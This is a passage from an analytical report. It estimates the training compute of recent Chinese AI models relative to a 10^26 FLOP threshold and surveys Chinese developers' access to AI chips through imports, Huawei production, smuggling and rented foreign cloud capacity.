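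On the other hand, Moonshot also had computing capacity outside the cluster. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports the US government's allegation that Moonshot bought systems with Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation, and rented time on foreign clouds. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company can use Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rents or owns them. The number of chips is unknown, but to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days at 30% utilisation, Moonshot would have needed more computing power from the Blackwells than from the entire Alibaba cluster.

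K3's million-token context window probably adds little to its training compute. In 69 of its 93 layers, attention uses the same amount of compute per token regardless of passage length. In the other 24, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so compute per token grows with length. Moonshot lengthened the training passages in four stages, from about 8,000 tokens to a million. By a rough count from the published dimensions, attention in those 24 layers adds about 3% to the compute per token at 8,000 tokens, but makes it nearly five times as large at a million. Developers usually train on very long passages only briefly. If 1% of the tokens came in million-token passages, total training compute would rise by about 4%.

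Moonshot also reports that K3 turns compute into ability 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this is irrelevant to how many FLOP the run took.

A reasonable central estimate for K3's training compute is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. K3 would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if its training set were unusually small, so it is better evidence than any of the 2024 models that a Chinese developer has passed that threshold. It is very unlikely to have passed 10^26.

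K3's test scores add little to this. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calculates a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This puts K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, but OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. The White House official Michael Kratsios has also accused Moonshot, without providing evidence, of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, an estimate of K3's training compute from its test scores would probably be too high, for the same reason as with GLM-4-Plus.

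### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. That is less than half of K3's active count, so each token costs less than half as much:

6 × 49 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token

V4 Pro is far below 10^26 FLOP, and whether it is above 10^25 depends on a fairly small difference in training data. It would have reached 10^25 at about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 340 trillion, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of all high-quality public text. V4 Pro is more than twice the size of V3, so DeepSeek almost certainly pretrained it from scratch. Training it on V3's 15 trillion tokens would have taken 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and twice as many tokens would have taken 8.8 × 10^24. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B on about 36 trillion tokens, which would have taken 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP for V4 Pro.

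K3's technical report offers an explanation for why so many Chinese models are around this level. It argues that developers of open models spent two years improving reinforcement learning and long-running agents while most of their base models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot presents K3 as a deliberate break with that pattern, while DeepSeek concentrated on reducing the compute needed to process long passages. If that account is right, the low figures for 2025 and early 2026 reflect what developers chose to build as well as how many chips they had.

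GLM-5.2 seems to belong to the smaller group. K3's report lists GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, among the models with roughly a trillion parameters. The version number suggests, though not reliably, that Zhipu trained GLM-5 further instead of starting again. Kimi K2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and K3 all use between 3% and 4% of their parameters on each token, and the older DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5%. In that range, a trillion-parameter model would have 30 to 55 billion active parameters, and training it on 15 to 35 trillion tokens would take between 2.7 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP with 35 trillion tokens would require about 480 billion active parameters, nearly half of the total.

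### The Qwen flagships

Alibaba's models are harder to estimate because the active parameter count is also missing. Qwen 3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion total parameters, according to *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型*, an article by 陈 and 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet LatePost. Qwen3-Max had about a trillion, so Alibaba must have pretrained a larger base model after September 2025, perhaps for an earlier release in the 3.x series.

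If Qwen 3.8 Max uses 3% to 5.5% of its parameters, like the models above, it has between 72 and 132 billion active, and training it on 36 trillion tokens would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-235B uses a higher share, with 22 billion active parameters, or 9.4% of its total. At that share, Qwen 3.8 Max would have about 225 billion active and would have taken 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26 with the same data, it would need about 460 billion active, or 19% of its total. That would be a strange design for a large Chinese model in 2026, because it would give up much of the compute saving that makes mixture-of-experts models attractive. With 9.4% active, it would need about 74 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

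Of the released models, Qwen4-Max is the one whose training compute is hardest to estimate. Alibaba launched it in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. The new generation number suggests a new pretraining run, and Alibaba is one of China's largest cloud companies, so a run several times the size of Qwen 3.8 Max's is possible. But the compute formula can't be applied without a parameter count. If Alibaba used 50 trillion tokens, the model would need more than 330 billion active parameters to pass 10^26, about three times as many as K3 has.

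### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 100 days after those of K3. According to Raschka's comparison, both models have 93 layers, 69 of which use attention that takes a fixed amount of compute per token. In the other 24, K3.1 Pro attends to at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them, as K3 does.

Moonshot could have made this change without repeating the pretraining. In 2025, DeepSeek switched an existing model to the same kind of attention by training it on roughly a trillion more tokens. Doing the same for K3 would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the central estimate. Even if Moonshot added 10 trillion tokens, the total would rise only from about 3 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

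The timing also makes 10^26 unlikely. At 30% utilisation, 20,000 H200s can do about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Even if Moonshot had used the entire cluster for K3.1 Pro from the day it released K3's weights, and all that compute counted as further training of K3, the total for both models would be about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What could reinforcement learning add?

These estimates cover only pretraining, but the legal definitions also count reinforcement learning. K3 is the best Chinese model for judging how much compute that adds, because Moonshot published some of the numbers. Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models, one for each combination of three subject areas (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to imitate all nine. For tasks that involve running programs, it created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) across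 training and evaluation.

This number allows a rough calculation. Writing a token and then learning from it takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter. If every sandbox hosted one attempt of 50,000 tokens:

51.2 million × 50,000 × 8 × 104.2 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 7% of the central estimate for pretraining. Attempts of 200,000 tokens would take four times as much compute, and the extra attention computation at that length would bring the total to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the pretraining estimate.

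The attempt length is a guess, and the other inputs are rough. Some sandboxes served only for evaluation, and the model may have made several attempts in others. Moonshot could also have discarded many attempts without training on them, which would save most of the compute. But the count leaves out mathematics problems and ordinary conversation, which don't need a sandbox. Training the final model to imitate the teachers also takes compute, because a teacher has to process each answer the final model writes.

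None of this is likely to bring K3 to 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning would have to supply another 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require an average of more than half a million tokens per sandbox, even counting the extra attention compute. It would also occupy 20,000 H200s for about 137 days at 30% utilisation, and utilisation is usually lower when a model is generating text, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

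It is also unclear how much of this compute would count under the European rules. They exempt separate models that the new model learned from, which arguably covers Moonshot's nine teachers. But all nine started from K3's own base model, so a regulator could instead treat them as part of the same development process.

Reinforcement learning would matter more for a larger model. If a developer spent 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and half that amount on reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26 even though pretraining alone fell well short.

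### ByteDance's reported model

陈 and 高 published the first public report of ByteDance's very large model in LatePost on 6 August 2026. They wrote that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, that the plan was at an early stage, and that the company might never release the result. Xiang Liang, who leads the foundation-model group in Seed, ByteDance's AI division, was to run the project. ByteDance was considering the model partly because its language models had fallen behind those of Chinese competitors. Some in the company preferred one large jump in size to catching up gradually, and a person close to Seed compared it to a gamble.

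The *Financial Times* went further the next day, reporting that ByteDance was already training a model with around 10 trillion parameters to rival Anthropic's Mythos and was early in pretraining, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*. *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5* (2026), from another Chinese technology outlet, 智东西, adds that pretraining was to take three to six months and that ByteDance would settle the model's exact size later. Reuters could not verify the story and ByteDance did not immediately comment, according to Entrepreneur's *From TikTok to Frontier AI*.

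The two sizes are compatible, since 10 trillion is more than 5 trillion. The more important difference is whether the run has begun. If ByteDance was still discussing it in early August, a large part of it is unlikely to be done by the end of the year, whereas a run already under way by then might finish. Both descriptions could be partly right if ByteDance had started a preliminary run but had not yet committed to the full one, which would also explain why the final size was undecided.

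Two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) still referred to plans for the model. None of these August reports describes the training as finished. If pretraining began around the start of August and takes three to six months, it will end between early November 2026 and early February 2027, with the year-end deadline near the middle of that range. If it began in September, it would end between December and March.

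The training location is also unreported. The only hint is a passing remark in the 钛媒体 article that Seed's staff argued over whether to train on competitors' outputs after a deployment of Blackwell chips. The United States bars the sale of Blackwells to Chinese companies, so ByteDance may well be using them in data centres abroad. If the large model is being trained there, it would count under the broadest reading of the forecast but not under the one that requires a run in China. This is only an inference, as the article does not connect those chips with the large model.

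Even if the model does have 10 trillion parameters, its training compute could be on either side of 10^26. The active count decides how many tokens ByteDance would need:

| Active parameters | Share of 10 trillion | Tokens needed for 10^26 FLOP | Compute with 30 trillion tokens | Compute with 50 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1% | 167 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
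| 200 billion | 2% | 83 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| 300 billion | 3% | 56 trillion | 5.4 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 400 billion | 4% | 42 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 500 billion | 5% | 33 trillion | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

If the model activates 3.7% of its parameters, as K3 does, it would have 375 billion active parameters and would need about 44 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B. If ByteDance chose 5 trillion parameters and the same share, it would need 89 trillion tokens, which is much less plausible. ByteDance's share may also be lower than K3's, because larger mixture-of-experts models have tended to activate a smaller share of their parameters, as V4 Pro does compared with DeepSeek-V3.

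A shortage of text is unlikely to prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP, though it could make ByteDance stop somewhat earlier. In its article, 钛媒体 doubts that enough data exists for a 10-trillion-parameter model. It cites DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that a developer who doubles a model's parameters should also double its training data. Under the rule of thumb often taken from that study, 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 200 trillion tokens, or two-thirds of the estimated stock of good public text. But the study was about dense models, and developers of mixture-of-experts models choose the amount of data with the active parameter count in mind. With 300 billion active parameters, the same rule would give just 6 trillion tokens. The best amount for such a model is probably well above 6 trillion and well below 200 trillion.

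Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train Doubao-pro in 2024. If that is right, a 10^26 FLOP run would be only four times larger. Over six months, such a run would need roughly 21,000 H100-equivalents at 30% utilisation.

A middle case of 300 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens comes to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a completed pretraining run has perhaps a little under an even chance of passing 10^26. ByteDance is considerably less likely to pass it before 1 January 2027, because the company must also have gone ahead with the run roughly on the schedule the *Financial Times* described. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to make up a shortfall in time, since most of it comes after pretraining.

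A closed model already on the market could in principle be larger than outsiders realise. ByteDance released Seed 2.0 in February and later Seed 2.1 Pro, and the August reports give no size for either. Seed 2.1 Pro ranked only 21st on the global leaderboard that 钛媒体 cites, where K3 was second. That ranking doesn't prove its training run was small, but if the run had reached 10^26 FLOP, ByteDance would have had less reason to bet on a much larger model.

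The ranges below are based on judgement rather than a statistical model, and are meant to cover about 90% of the probability. The figures for K3 and K3.1 Pro allow for reinforcement learning, and the others are for pretraining only.

| Model | Inputs | Estimate (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | New run; 104.2 billion active (published); tokens undisclosed, probably 16 to 100 trillion; about 20,000 Nvidia chips (reported) | 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 | Moderate |
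| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Probably K3 trained further, with 1 to 10 trillion more tokens (assumed) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 | Fairly low |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Base newer than Qwen3-Max; 2.4 trillion total (reported); 72 to 225 billion active and about 36 trillion tokens (assumed) | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 | Low |
| Qwen4-Max | Probably a new run; no usable inputs | None | Roughly 10^25 to somewhat above 10^26 | Very low |
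| DeepSeek V4 Pro | New run; 49 billion active (published); 15 to 45 trillion tokens (assumed) | 9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | Moderate |
| GLM-5.2 | Probably GLM-5 trained further; 30 to 55 billion active and 15 to 35 trillion tokens (assumed) | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | Low |
| ByteDance's reported model | New run, in early pretraining in August; 5 to 10 trillion total (reported); 150 to 500 billion active and 30 to 60 trillion tokens (assumed) | 8 × 10^25 if completed | 2.7 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 if completed | Very low |

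## How much computing power can Chinese developers use?

Chinese developers together have many times the computing power that one 10^26 FLOP run needs. Finishing such a run in 90 days takes about 43,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, or roughly 17,000 B300-equivalents if each is worth 2.5 H100s. In December 2026, the researchers Pilz and Khan estimated that ByteDance's Seed division alone had access to about 350,000 B300-equivalents, and DeepSeek to about 35,000, though only part of either total could go into a single run.

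The chips come from four sources: legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and data centres abroad that rent to Chinese customers. American export rules affect all four. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. In December 2024 it also restricted exports of the memory that AI chips need. A year later it partly reversed the chip ban, announcing that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which is far more powerful than anything the company could previously sell in China.

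### A forecast for 2026

The Substrate, an online publication, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The forecast comes from a simulation that adds up several sources of supply many times, each time picking a plausible value for every uncertain input, to produce a range of totals.

| Source | Share of forecast | B300-equivalents | H100-equivalents |
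|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | About 60% | 190,000 | 480,000 |
| Huawei's domestic production | About 25% | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through proxies | About 15% | 50,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | | 320,000 | 800,000 |

The import figure starts from the American rule of January 2026 that made H200 sales possible, which caps exports of each chip to China at half of its US sales. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that China could buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents under the cap. Since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, The Substrate's central estimate implies about 480,000 H200s, a little over half of the cap. For Huawei, the model assumes that a memory shortage limits the number of finished chips, even though China can make processors in large quantities.

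The Substrate adds that 320,000 B300-equivalents could train about six models the size of Grok-4 at the same time. The forecast therefore implied that China would have enough chips for one 10^26 run. Even the low end of its interval for the year's new supply is almost nine times 17,000 B300-equivalents. The forecast does not specify who will get the chips or when they will arrive.

### Few H200s reached the mainland

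The US approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to export records that a US House committee released in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The number is close to the CNAS estimate of the cap. But the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", and the records don't confirm any deliveries.

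In July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The Chinese government was the obstacle, as it wants its companies to rely less on American technology.

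By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

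Assuming a price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion in sales amounts to roughly 60,000 to 96,000 H200s. The top of that price range is roughly what the faster B300 costs. Reuters' sources said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Washington had approved ten buyers, so even if all ten had received that many, the total would be 100,000, which is reasonably consistent with the estimate from sales.

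The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. They would have cost at least $15 billion at the same prices, over six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kessler's testimony also seems to rule out a large stockpile before July. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the revenue for most of the chips, or intermediaries may have bought them through other countries. The 600,000 figure could also be wrong, since it comes from two anonymous sources.

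If H200s that have to stay in Hong Kong count as acquired, China acquired about 240,000 B300-equivalents of H200s, somewhat more than The Substrate's import forecast. If only chips that reached the mainland count, the figure is probably 40,000 at most, about a fifth of the forecast. The mainland figure is much more relevant to training. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that Hong Kong can't power the chips that have to stay there. At up to about 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would need around 420 megawatts before cooling.

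Late deliveries further limit what the H200s can contribute. The first arrived only in August, and a 90-day run has to start by 2 October to finish before 2027. A company that had 10,000 new H200s running by the start of October could get about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP from them by the end of the year. That is a useful addition to an existing cluster but less than a quarter of the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP run.

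### Why memory limits Huawei's output

Huawei is the main domestic supplier. Its Ascend chips do arithmetic on processor dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a larger wafer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside these dies and supplies the data. Each HBM unit is a stack of memory dies with thousands of short connections to the processor, and these stacks are also difficult to make.

China can make enough processor dies for the Ascend AI chips that Huawei is expected to finish in 2026. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates in *huawei ascend production ramp* that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was on course to have capacity for about 60,000 advanced wafers per month in 2026. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei also obtained nearly three million dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made for it in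 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. Epoch AI estimates, in a study of Huawei's chip roadmap, that the company will finish 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which would need only three million dies at two per chip.

HBM is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 restrictions, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The main domestic producer, CXMT, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, but it takes about five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip, so wafers CXMT started after July will not add to the year's chip output. Huawei also has to share CXMT's memory with other Chinese chip designers, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75%.

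Huawei has responded by designing a chip that does without HBM. Half of the units in Epoch AI's estimate are the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory that CXMT can already make in volume:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
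| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller producer XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI gives the unit counts, the total of 880,000 and the speed of the 950 series, which is about half that of an H100. The other figures in the last column follow from these and imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100 on paper.

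Less than a seventh of this computing power comes from chips with domestic HBM. Without the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR, Huawei would have made about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked HBM. Epoch AI now puts the 2025 figure at 800,000 finished chips, so SemiAnalysis seems to have underestimated how much foreign memory Huawei had or could get. Estimates for 2026, including Epoch AI's, therefore deserve caution.

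Huawei's 950 series is slower than the 910C, which McGuire says may be a sign that Huawei struggles to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI explains more specifically that Huawei cut each processor die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because larger dies are more likely to contain defects and SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's. On that account, Huawei gave up speed per chip to get more working chips, and the number of dies is still not the limit.

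Huawei's chips are not all equally useful for training. It designed the 950PR for prefill, when a model processes a user's prompt before answering. Like training, prefill involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data, so the 950PR could probably do some training. But its memory is only half as fast as the 910C's, which would tend to lower utilisation. Huawei scheduled the more suitable 950DT for the fourth quarter, too late for most runs that finish in 2026. The 910C is available, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in practice. At that rate, Huawei's 430,000 units would be equivalent to about 260,000 H100s.

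Software is another limitation. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia when it could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Huawei, however, trained Pangu Ultra on Ascend chips, and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* assesses the technical plausibility of this and other claims.

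### Why the estimates of domestic supply differ

Estimates of China's domestic output in 2026 differ by a factor of about ten:

| Estimate | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, domestic HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| The Substrate | Not given | About 200,000 |
| CNAS, all Chinese factories | Not given | Under 450,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | About 650,000 |
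| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | About 1.3 million |

The conversions for McGuire's cases assume the same chip speeds as Epoch AI's figures and the mix he specifies, which is half 910Cs and half 950s. The CNAS figure comes from CNAS's statement that 900,000 H200s would be more than twice the expected output of Chinese factories.

The estimates differ mostly because they include different things. Epoch AI's lowest figure shows what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory, while its higher one adds everything Huawei is likely to use this year. The Substrate's number for Huawei is close to Epoch AI's lowest figure, perhaps because it focuses on chips that need HBM and puts Ascends made abroad in a separate category. It also seems to include few 950PRs, which supply over 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's total.

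The other reason is that estimates have risen over time. McGuire called 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI's central estimate for that year is now 800,000, whereas the US Commerce Department had expected 200,000.

Comparisons with the United States can make these disagreements look smaller than they are. IFP (the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank) estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no chip exports or smuggling. Nvidia produces more than 33 times as much computing power as Huawei in McGuire's median case, and about 26 times as much in Epoch AI's estimate. The three ratios are similar, but IFP compares two countries, and the other two compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide production. If Epoch AI counted only Huawei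 chips with domestic HBM, its ratio would be nearly 200 to one.

Both think tanks also estimated the effect of large chip exports, but neither scenario occurred. IFP's ratio would fall below four to one if the United States approved the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but President Trump declined to allow it. McGuire calculated the effect of exporting three million H200s in 2026, which is more than three times the later cap and at least thirty times the number that seem to have reached the mainland.

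The Substrate's forecast was probably right about the rough amount of new hardware, but newer evidence shows that more of it consists of Huawei chips, which are hard to train on, and less of it of H200s, which are ready to use. Changing only the forecast's H200 figure, to 30,000 B300-equivalents, lowers the total to about 160,000, near the bottom of its interval. Also replacing its Huawei figure with Epoch AI's higher estimate of about 350,000 B300-equivalents raises the total to around 430,000.

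### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. The Substrate puts illicit supply at about 50,000 B300-equivalents, nearly three times what a 10^26 run needs. That figure covers both Nvidia chips that enter China despite the restrictions and Ascends whose dies Huawei obtains from foreign factories through proxies. Huawei has used proxies on a large scale before, to obtain the three million TSMC dies.

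Huawei also depends on a third kind of smuggling, that of HBM alone. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 80,000 chips with memory smuggled this year and an unspecified share of the 430,000 910Cs. Epoch AI doubts that this route can grow enough to change the overall comparison with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. But a few tens of thousands of smuggled chips could be enough for a single run above 10^26 FLOP if one developer had them all.

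Public evidence about particular developers is mostly allegations, such as the US government's claim that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell smuggling from legal rental. Megaspeed, a data-centre operator based in Singapore, rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Investigators have looked into whether some of its chips reached China, which the company denies (Croucher, 2026, *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*). A Chinese developer would have had use of the chips whether they stayed abroad or entered China.

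### Chips rented abroad

For most of 2026, American rules barred Chinese companies from owning advanced Nvidia chips but let them rent the same chips from a cloud provider. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. McGuire found no evidence of any large AI cluster abroad that a Chinese company both owned and operated, so this kind of training depends on renting from foreign companies.

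*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of US computing power. The upper limit is an estimate of what is left after American laboratories have rented what they need, and it is far above anything in press reports. If those reports are accurate, the true figure is likely around 670,000. The article also cites a simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, which produced a figure of about 1 million. That amount would raise China's total access to computing power by at least 80%.

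Pilz and Khan estimate that roughly a third of the computing power available to Chinese developers is abroad. The other figures are broadly consistent with that. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's stock at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If 1 million rented chips are additional to that stock, 26% to 29% of the total is abroad. If the stock already includes them, the share is 36% to 40%.

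These estimates cover chips that Chinese companies control for a time, not every chip that runs a Chinese model. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American-equipped data centres help Chinese models spread around the world. But when an American company downloads Kimi K3 and runs it for its own customers, Moonshot gets no additional training capacity. At most, Moonshot saves some of the chips it would have needed to serve those customers itself.

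A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricted the rental route. Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent headquartered there. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the aim as closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

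The rule probably came too late to affect whether a Chinese developer passes 10^26 FLOP in 2026. A 90-day run that will finish by the end of December was already more than half complete on 19 November. The rule could still affect such a run if an operator cut off a Chinese customer partway through, but there is no public report of that. It could affect runs in 2027 much more.

### Which developers have the chips?

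National totals can hide how unevenly developers share the hardware. Pilz and Khan's estimates for two of them are:

| Developer | B300-equivalents | 80% interval | H100-equivalents | Multiple of a 90-day 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Seed | 350,000 | 180,000 to 690,000 | 880,000 | About 20 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 20,000 to 64,000 | 88,000 | About 2 |

The intervals extend about a factor of two in each direction, and the true figure should fall outside them one time in five. Even so, the low end for ByteDance is almost three times the high end for DeepSeek. Pilz, Khan, McGuire and CNAS all argue for tighter export controls, which could affect their estimates, though it is not obvious in which direction. A high figure for rented chips suggests a gap in the rules, and a low figure for Huawei suggests that the existing rules work.

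The estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for ByteDance is plausible. It is about a third of ChinaTalk's national total of 2.5 to 2.8 million, which is a lot for one company but not unreasonable for one of the largest buyers of AI chips in China. The national total is very uncertain, however. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts from demand, estimating that serving users takes about 430,000 H100-equivalents. It adds a cluster of about 128,000 for training and research, for a minimum of 558,000. It then assumes that the country's chips do useful work only 20% of the time on average, because many are in reserve, in transit or not fully online, and divides by 0.2 to get 2.8 million. Assuming 40% would give 1.4 million. ChinaTalk's separate supply-side estimate gives some support to the 2.8 million figure.

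The demand estimate also suggests what share of a developer's hardware is available for training, since the training cluster is 23% of the 558,000. At that share, ByteDance would have about 80,000 B300-equivalents for training and research, or 41,000 at the low end of Pilz and Khan's interval. Either is more than twice what a 90-day run above 10^26 FLOP needs. DeepSeek would have only about 8,000, less than half the requirement, and even the top of its interval would fall slightly short. To complete such a run in 90 days, DeepSeek would have to use about half of all its chips.

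A national average gives only a rough estimate for any one company. ByteDance serves very many users through Doubao, so its training share could be lower than 23%. DeepSeek's could be higher, because it may be willing to let its users wait while it trains a new model. But the comparison explains why ByteDance is the most likely Chinese developer to pass 10^26 in the near term, and why a smaller company might not attempt it even with enough chips in total. Moonshot's reported 20,000 H200s are equivalent to about 8,000 B300s, roughly the same as this estimate for DeepSeek's training share.

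Developers also differ in how much they can spend. On Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, renting the computing power for a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $225 million, slightly more than Zhipu spent on all its research computing in the year to mid-2025. ByteDance can afford such a run much more easily, and it may already control the chips it would need.

McGuire reports that US cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones in late 2025, and that Goldman Sachs projected the ratio would reach nine by 2027. He attributes the gap mainly to the export controls, since a company has little reason to build data centres for chips it can't buy. Weaker demand or more cautious management could also explain some of it. Chinese companies wanted far more H200 chips than Beijing let in, which gives his explanation some support. It also shows that the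 Chinese government's own import policy was holding back investment by the second half of 2026.

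## Could the available chips be combined into one run of 10^26 FLOP?

The available chips could in principle be combined into one run of 10^26 FLOP. Such a run needs about 43,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation, and a single Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has probably had almost twice that many since August 2026. However, the two largest documented runs on Chinese chips, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, each used only about 10^25 FLOP, and Meituan's cluster would have needed almost a year to reach 10^26. Developers also need most of their chips for experiments and for serving users.

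### How many chips a run needs

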